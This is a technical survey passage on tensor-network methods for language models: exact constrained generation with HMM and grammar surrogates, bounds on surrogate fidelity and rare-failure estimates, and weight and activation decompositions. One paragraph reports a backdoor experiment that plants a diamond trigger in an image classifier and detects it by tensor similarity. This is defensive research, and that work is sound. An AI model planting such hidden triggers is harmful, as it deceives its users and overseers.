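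A finite automaton can't check nested structure of unlimited depth, as in program code. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) extends the exact calculation to deterministic context-free grammars, which cover the syntax of formats such as JSON. The automaton for such a grammar keeps a stack of unfinished items. It must clear the top item before the rest, so the algorithm sums over every point in the text where the top item could be finished. The inside algorithm for PCFGs sums over dividing points in the same way, and both algorithms take time polynomial in the length of the text.

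For balanced brackets of up to ten symbols, the results matched a brute-force sum over all strings. Scribner and colleagues also report that Ctrl-G's memory use grows exponentially with length on this task, while their method's grows linearly. That comparison used one type of bracket. A finite automaton only has to count open brackets in this case, so the exponential growth comes from how Scribner and colleagues encoded the stack. With two types, an automaton has to store the type of every open bracket, so exponential growth is unavoidable.

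The tests used randomly initialised two-state HMMs, not surrogates for a language model. Applying the method to a language model also requires matching the grammar's symbols to the model's tokens, which may split a symbol or join it to a space. Simple phrase detectors have the same problem, since an automaton that detects only one tokenisation of a forbidden phrase can miss the phrase when it is tokenised differently.

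### How faithful the surrogates are

A surrogate must be accurate to estimate probabilities, though not to satisfy constraints. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) examined an HMM trained on text from GPT-2 Large. They compared its next-word predictions for "they fired the coach after just one" and "they fired the employee after just one". The predictions were almost identical, although "season" and "game" should be much more likely in the sentence about the coach.

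Their alternative, LTLA, uses the transformer's own vector for the text so far. A linear layer converts this vector into a probability for each hidden state, and an HMM then predicts the continuation from those probabilities. Compared with a standard HMM, this lowered perplexity by 10–15% on continuations and by 60% on the next token alone.

These improvements put a lower bound on the standard HMM's error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the language model p to the surrogate q. This divergence is the average of log p(x) − log q(x) over texts x that the language model generates. The test texts came from GPT-2, so any reduction in the surrogate's log-perplexity is an equal reduction in KL divergence. A 60% drop in perplexity reduces the divergence by 0.92 nats. LTLA's divergence cannot be negative, so the standard HMM's must have been at least 0.92 nats for the next token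 alone.

Better fidelity did not always improve control much. In a test of avoiding toxic language, GPT-2's average maximum toxicity score was 0.385. A standard HMM reduced it to 0.163 and LTLA to 0.152, while adding 14% to generation time.

LTLA still passes all information about the text so far through one hidden state, so the limit of log D for a chain's bond also applies to it. The limit implies a minimum KL divergence. For any past x, the surrogate's prediction q(y | x) is a weighted average of the predictions from its D states. It is therefore at most D · m(y), where m(y) is the unweighted average of those predictions. Substituting this into the definition gives

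KL ≥ I(X; Y) − log D

where I(X; Y) is the mutual information between past and future in the language model's text. Extrapolating the growth law of Chen and colleagues to 32 tokens gives about 45 bits for the two halves of a text. An HMM with 32,768 states can carry only 15, so its divergence would be at least 30 bits, or 21 nats. The estimate is rough, because the law comes from much longer texts and from other models, but it suggests that an HMM of this size is far from an accurate copy.

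### What a surrogate certifies

For any event E, such as the appearance of a forbidden phrase, the surrogate's error satisfies

|p(E) − q(E)| ≤ TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL/2)

with KL in nats. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any event. The second step is Pinsker's inequality.

A KL divergence of 0.02 nats would be very small for a whole text, yet the error in a probability could still reach √0.01 = 0.1. This may be accurate enough to check whether a model mentions the weather in about half of its texts, but not to estimate a failure probability of 0.0001, which is a thousand times smaller than the permitted error. KL divergence also adds up over tokens, so an average of 0.02 nats per token gives 2 nats for 100 tokens. The error bound is then 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities never differ by more than 1.

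A sharper bound compares only the probabilities that the two models give to the event, because the KL divergence between whether it happens under each model can't exceed the divergence between their distributions over full texts. If the surrogate gives a failure probability of 0.0001 and the divergence over full texts is 0.02 nats, the true probability can be as high as 0.0063, or 63 times the surrogate's figure. A surrogate also can't prove that a failure never happens, since a softmax gives every sequence of tokens some positive probability.

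Sampling the original model can give a better guarantee. If 30,000 independently sampled texts contain no failure, the failure rate is below 0.0001 with 95% confidence. Sampling needs no surrogate, and the same texts can be checked for many kinds of failure.

A surrogate is still useful for studying rare events, if we use it to find examples and the original model to weigh them. A chain can sample texts from q on the condition that E happens, however rare E is. The transformer then gives the exact probability p(x) of each sampled text x, and

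p(E) = q(E) × the average of p(x)/q(x) over these texts

If q(E) is 0.0001 and the average ratio is 3, the estimate for the original model is 0.0003. This method, importance sampling, gives the correct answer on average if q is positive for every text in E that p can produce. But a poor surrogate makes the ratios vary widely, so a few texts to which it assigns too little probability can dominate the estimate.

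### The entanglement bound on perplexity

Gallego and Orús also used tensor networks to derive a limit on how well any syntactic model can predict text. They consider a block of words that forms one phrase, so a single bond connects it to the rest of the sentence. The square roots of the probabilities give a reduced density matrix ρ for the block, as in Bradley and colleagues' work on prefixes and suffixes.

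The diagonal entries of ρ are the probabilities of the possible word sequences in the block. Its eigenvalues λ correspond to the phrase's possible categories. The diagonal of such a matrix is always at least as spread out as its eigenvalues, so the entropy of the words is at least the entropy of the eigenvalues. With perplexity defined as 2 to the power of the entropy, this gives

perplexity ≥ 1 / (largest eigenvalue)

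So far the argument is correct. Gallego and Orús then take each eigenvalue to be the probability that the block forms a given category, multiplied by the probability that the rest of the sentence requires that category. Each factor is a product of MERGE probabilities. They estimate that the perplexity is at least about (1/p_max)ⁿ⁻¹, where p_max is the largest MERGE probability and n is the number of words. This bound grows exponentially with n.

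This contradicts another inequality in the same derivation, by which the entropy of the eigenvalues is at most the logarithm of the number of categories. The eigenvalues of a density matrix sum to 1, so with 30 categories the largest is at least 1/30, and the lower bound on perplexity cannot exceed 30, however long the sentence is.

The error arises because Gallego and Orús include the normalisation factor 1/Z in the density matrix but leave it out of the eigenvalues. Suppose a grammar has only two possible merges, "his" with "guitar" and "plays" with the resulting noun phrase, each with joint probability 0.5. The only complete phrase with this tree is "plays his guitar", so the perplexity is 1. The formula without Z gives an eigenvalue of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a minimum perplexity of 4, which is impossible. Z is also 0.25, so dividing by it gives an eigenvalue of 1 and the correct perplexity.

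The perplexity of a whole block usually grows exponentially with its length, because each additional word adds some uncertainty. For example, five words, each with ten equally likely choices, have a joint perplexity of 100,000. The entanglement bound does not reflect this growth, because it depends only on the category that the block passes to the rest of the sentence. The bound therefore sets no useful limit on how well syntactic models can predict long sentences.

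### Claims about quantum computers

Gallego and Orús conclude that quantum information tools can "validate, simulate, assess, and improve" language models. They describe a quantum circuit with one two-body gate for each MERGE tensor. Measuring its output would produce sentences with a given syntax tree, each with the probability the model assigns it. They don't report any experiments with such a circuit or tests of an existing language model.

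They call perfect random sampling of language impossible with classical technology, because ordinary programs use pseudo-random numbers. But an ordinary computer can draw random numbers from a hardware device that measures physical noise, and then sample exactly from a PCFG by choosing one rule at a time, or from a chain with the algorithm of Miller and colleagues.

The quantum circuit is efficient when the model is a loop-free network with small bonds, but an ordinary computer can already contract such a network exactly. A quantum computer would only estimate, from repeated measurements, probabilities that we can calculate directly. To validate a transformer this way, we would first have to replace it with such a network, and the result would be subject to the same error bounds as any other surrogate.

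## Does decomposing a model's weights reveal the same structure?

When researchers decompose a transformer's weights instead of its probability tensor, the bonds link steps of a calculation, not parts of a text. This can explain how a layer works, but most layers process each token separately, so their weights alone cannot show how words depend on each other. A decomposition can help show that only if it includes attention or analyses vectors to which attention has already added information from other words.

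### Bonds between parts of a calculation

Orús, who co-wrote the 2017 proposal about syntax, has since also worked on weights. Hamreras, Singh and Orús (2025) argue in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* that replacing weight matrices with small tensor networks could make neural networks smaller and easier to analyse. They note that the bond dimensions of a tensor network are not directly related to the rank of the matrix it replaces.

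Two 4 × 4 matrices show how much the two numbers can differ. We can write each row number as a pair of binary digits (i₁, i₂) and each column number as a pair (j₁, j₂). A chain of two tensors then has one bond, which separates i₁ and j₁ from i₂ and j₂.

- The identity matrix has rank 4. Its entry is 1 when i₁ = j₁ and i₂ = j₂. Each condition involves only one side of the bond, so one bond value is enough.
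- The matrix with a 1 in each corner and zeros elsewhere has rank 1. Its entry is 1 when i₁ = i₂ and j₁ = j₂. Each side determines the other, so the bond needs four values.

The bond dimension therefore depends on how one numbers the neurons, even though renumbering them consistently throughout a network leaves its behaviour unchanged.

Hamreras and colleagues suggest treating the numbers on a bond as intermediate features. They trained a small handwritten-digit classifier containing a two-tensor chain with 32 bond values. For each value, they took the 100 images that activated it most and the 100 that activated it least, and recorded the share of the most common digit in the purer group. The average was 83%, whereas a feature unrelated to the digits would score below 20%. But they acknowledge that bond features are no more selective than those of an ordinary layer. Because of gauge freedom,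 the features also depend on an arbitrary choice of tensors, as in a matrix product state.

### Where a transformer combines words

In *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, Taylor (2024) draws the language model GPT-2 as a tensor diagram. Its labelled lines index the position in the text (up to 1,024), the vocabulary (50,257 tokens), the entries of each token's vector (768), the parallel attention heads in each layer (12) and the entries of the smaller vectors inside each head (64). Tensor notation has no symbol for nonlinear functions, so Taylor draws a bubble around everything that must be contracted before the function is applied.

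In this diagram, only the attention pattern, the table of attention weights, acts on the position index. The MLPs hold most of the parameters, but they cannot move information between tokens. Fixing the attention pattern for a given text makes the attention step linear, so one can follow a path through heads in several layers by multiplying their matrices. Taylor uses this to construct an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) uses the notation to design new models instead of analysing trained ones.

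The attention pattern comes from a score for each pair of tokens, xᵀMy, where x is the vector of the token that receives information and y is the vector of the token that supplies it. In GPT-2, M has 768 rows and columns, but its rank is at most 64 because it is the product of two matrices joined by a 64-value index inside the head. That shared index is the closest thing in the weights to a bond between two words, but it limits only the rank of M, not the rank of the probability tensor.

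M is the sum of a symmetric part, which stays the same when rows and columns swap, and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign. If M were purely symmetric, swapping the vectors x and y would not change the score, so a head could not treat "verb receives from noun" differently from "noun receives from verb". O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, summarises these parts for each trained head as a point in a tetrahedron. The points cluster near those of rank-1 matrices. This suggests that trained heads have a simpler structure than a rank of 64 allows, although a matrix of higher rank can have a similar summary. O'Desky also notes that the relationship between such properties and language processing is poorly understood.

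### A bilinear layer worked by hand

A standard MLP applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, so a small tensor of weights cannot describe it exactly. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) study a variant without this function. The variant applies two matrices, W and V, to the input and multiplies the results entry by entry. In their language-modelling tests, these layers performed as well as the usual design when trained for the same time, and slightly worse when trained on the same amount of data.

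Output a of a bilinear layer is the sum of b(a, i, j) xᵢxⱼ over all i and j, where b(a, i, j) = W(a, i) V(a, j). The three-index tensor b describes the layer completely. Take two inputs and two outputs, and let W have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) and V the rows (0, 1) and (1, −1). The outputs are x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), and the eight entries of the tensor form one matrix per output:

```
Output 1:   0   1        Output 2:   1  −1
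            0   0                    1  −1
```

Since x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, only the sum of the two off-diagonal entries affects the output. Symmetrising the tensor replaces both with their average:

```
Output 1:   0   ½        Output 2:   1   0
            ½   0                    0  −1
```

Output 1 is purely an interaction between the two inputs, so it is zero unless both are active. Output 2 is x₁² − x₂², which has no interaction term, although its original matrix had non-zero off-diagonal entries. The antisymmetric part of the matrix has no effect because the layer multiplies an input by itself, whereas attention compares two different tokens.

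Pearce and colleagues then find the eigenvectors of the symmetrised matrix. For output 1, the eigenvalues are ½ and −½, which gives

x₁x₂ = ½ (0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂)² − ½ (0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂)²

up to rounding. If only one input is active, the two terms cancel. If both equal 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.

The same pattern appears in a six-layer transformer trained on TinyStories, with sparse autoencoders used to define the layer's input and output features. One output feature is active on words such as "not" and makes "good" more likely to follow. It requires both a negation and an expectation of a negative word as input. Two eigenvalues of its matrix stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, which are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, as in the example above. Predictions from those two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation.

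Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this case, but low rank was common. In three language models, two eigenvectors were enough to predict most output features with a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active. In image classifiers, the leading eigenvectors from separate training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. The tree-gram routers' preferred tree shapes, in contrast, changed with the random seed. One weakness is that eigenvectors must be at right angles to each other, but meaningful directions need not be. In deep models, the method also depends on sparse autoencoders, which researchers must train on a data set.

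The "not good" circuit involves a relation between words, but the bilinear layer's tensor shows only part of it. Before the layer acts, attention has already brought the expectation of something bad from earlier words into the vector at "not". The tensor does not show which words it came from.

### When two networks compute the same function

The product x₁x₂ equals (½x₁ + ½x₂)² − (½x₁ − ½x₂)². A network that computes it this way uses two hidden units instead of one and has different weights, but its symmetrised tensor is the same. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* to define tensor similarity, the cosine of the angle between two networks' symmetrised tensors. It equals 1 exactly when the two functions differ only by a positive factor. The two ways of computing x₁x₂ therefore score 1, while x₁x₂ and x₁² − x₂² score 0.

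The comparison is weighted so that it equals an average over normally distributed inputs, but computing it requires only the model's weights. For instance, the similarity between x₁x₂ and x₁x₂ + x₁² − x₂² is 1/√5, or about 0.45.

Three stacked bilinear layers multiply together up to eight copies of the input, so the tensor for the whole stack has eight input indices. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid writing it out because it decomposes into a tree with identical tensors at each level. All eight leaves of this tree receive the same input vector, whereas a tree tensor network for an eight-word sentence has one leaf for each word. The branches therefore record the order of multiplications, not how words group into phrases.

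One of their tests used a backdoor, a hidden rule that only a specific trigger activates. They trained a classifier on photographs of house numbers, then continued training with a small black diamond added to 10% of the images and those images labelled "9". The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. The table shows how clearly each measure separated the versions before this change from those after it, calculated as the average similarity within each group minus the average similarity between the groups.

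| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

The last measure works best but requires knowing the trigger in advance.

They also compared 101 checkpoints of a two-layer transformer during training on The Pile, a large text dataset. The transformer had only attention layers and used a product of two linear patterns in place of the softmax. Tensor similarity divided training into distinct stages, whereas the other measures mainly separated the earliest checkpoints from the rest. Because this tensor includes attention, a change in how the model relates words would affect the similarity score, but the score would not show which words were involved. Normally distributed inputs are also very different from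 text, so some of the measured changes may concern inputs that no sentence produces. The method works only for networks built entirely from sums and products, which excludes most current language models.

### A whole transformer as one operator

In *TensorLens*, Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) include every part of a standard transformer by analysing one text at a time. They run the model on the text, then fix the attention patterns, the normalisation scale factors, and the ratio of output to input for each nonlinear function at their values from that run. Every step is then linear, and multiplying the steps gives a single tensor with four indices. Each entry shows how much one number in an input token's vector contributes to one number in an output token's vector.

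For 128 tokens with 768 numbers each, this tensor has about 9.7 billion entries. Atad and colleagues therefore compute only the part for one output position, which has about 75 million entries. They reduce that part to one number per input token. In one version, these numbers add up to the model's score for a chosen next token, apart from constant terms.

Of these methods, TensorLens comes closest to measuring dependence between words. It describes how much each word contributed to one calculation, whereas mutual information measures how the choice of one word varies with another across many texts. TensorLens also produces a new tensor for each text, so there is no fixed bond whose dimension could be compared with a chain's.

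Atad and colleagues tested TensorLens against older methods by hiding tokens in the order each method ranked them, most important first, and measuring how much the model's final vector changed. On film reviews read by BERT, a model that uses the words on both sides of each position, the best version of TensorLens scored 0.158 and all the older methods scored below 0.09. TensorLens had no advantage on models that predict the next token. An average of adjusted attention matrices scored the same on Pythia-1B and higher on Phi-1.5 (0.934 against 0.892). Atad and colleagues suggest that the test is less informative for such models because they rely mostly on nearby words.

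They also averaged the tensors from three examples of a relation, such as a teacher working at a school, and applied the average to new cases. For most relations, the results matched Pythia-1B's output more often than those of an earlier linear method. For some, such as the typical age for an occupation, both methods were close to random guessing.

The tensor reproduces the model's output exactly for the text it was built from, but it is less reliable for other inputs. Suppose one step squares its input, and the input is 3. Fixing the ratio of output to input turns the step into "multiply by 3", which correctly gives 9. For an input of 3.1 it gives 9.3, but the true value is 9.61. Atad and colleagues prove a bound on this kind of error, but the bound is always at least as large as the change in the model's output, so a method that predicted no change at all would also satisfy it.

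### Binding words to roles

"The actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" contain the same words, so adding up their word vectors gives the same result for both. A tensor product representation solves this by multiplying each word's vector, called the filler, by a vector for its role. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) propose that language models store sentences in this form. They decompose activations, not weights, so their results bear more directly on how a model combines words.

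For a small example, let the fillers be (1, 0) for "actor" and (0, 1) for "chef", and the roles (1, 0) for subject and (1, 1) for object. Each filler and role form a matrix of all products of their entries, and the sentence is the sum of these matrices:

```
actor sees chef:   1  0        chef sees actor:   1  1
                   1  1                           1  0
```

Multiplying either matrix by the column (1, −1) recovers the subject, because the column's dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. The result is (1, 0), "actor", for the first sentence and (0, 1), "chef", for the second.

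Zhang and McCoy tested the idea on sentences built from 77 occupations and five verbs, all of the form "the actor will see the chef." They fitted a tensor product representation, followed by a linear map, to the activations at the full stop. R² was above 0.60 for the language models Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, and above 0.90 for three models designed to represent whole sentences. In small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six symbols, replacing the activations with the fitted ones preserved the correct output 99.97% of the time.

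Each fit yielded several standard interpretability tools without separate training, including classifiers that identify the subject, verb or object, and sparse autoencoders with one feature for each word-role pair. Both performed about as well as trained versions. This suggests that the subject and object classifiers use the same word vectors and differ only in the role they extract.

The best evidence that the models use this structure comes from activation patching, which copies an activation from a model's run on one text into its run on another. After "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", the model should answer "linguist". Copying the right activation from this run into a run where "actor" replaces "linguist" changes the answer from "actor" to "linguist". Zhang and McCoy replaced the copied activation with one they calculated by swapping only the filler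 in the subject role. The effects of the two procedures correlated above 0.999 across layers and positions in all three language models.

These representations are compact. The sentences allow up to 77 × 5 × 77 = 29,645 combinations, and a bond would need that many values to distinguish them all. The representations in the patching test had fillers of 128 numbers and roles of four, for a total of 128 × 4 = 512 numbers. This fits the earlier finding that transformers store the belief states of independent processes in separate directions.

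The tests provide less evidence about syntax. Zhang and McCoy chose the roles by hand, and in their template the subject is always the second word and the object the sixth, so the fit cannot show whether the model encodes grammatical roles or word positions. They leave syntax trees to future work. In a syntax tree, a whole phrase would have to fill a role inside a larger phrase.

### When a factor stands for a hidden variable

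It is tempting to interpret the parts of any decomposition as topics or grammatical categories. Tarasov and colleagues explain when a probabilistic interpretation of this kind is valid, using the canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition. For three words, it has the form

p(w₁, w₂, w₃) = Σ λ(r) A(w₁, r) B(w₂, r) C(w₃, r), summed over r

If all the numbers are non-negative and suitably normalised, this is a naive Bayes model. It draws a hidden class r with probability λ(r), then draws each word independently given that class.

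The toy language of "he never sings" has such a decomposition with two classes, one singular and one plural. Its two-state chain already has this form, because the state never changes within a sentence.

A CP decomposition can also be unique where a chain is not. Tarasov and colleagues give a sufficient condition, called Kruskal's condition. Each of the matrices A, B and C has a value k, the largest number such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. With three words and R classes, the decomposition is unique, apart from scaling and the order of the classes, if the three values of k add up to at least 2R + 2. In the toy language each k is 2, so the total of 6 just meets the condition. Any exact decomposition with two terms must therefore separate singular from plural. If the choice of adverb did not depend on number, the total would be 5, and other decompositions with negative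 entries would fit equally well.

Tarasov and colleagues say that the requirements for a probabilistic interpretation are rarely met in language models, because most methods use factors that can be positive or negative and adjust them to reduce an approximation or task error. The tensor of a bilinear layer is also a CP decomposition, with one term for each hidden unit. In the network that computes x₁x₂ as a difference of two squares, the second unit has a coefficient of −1, which cannot be the probability of a hidden class.
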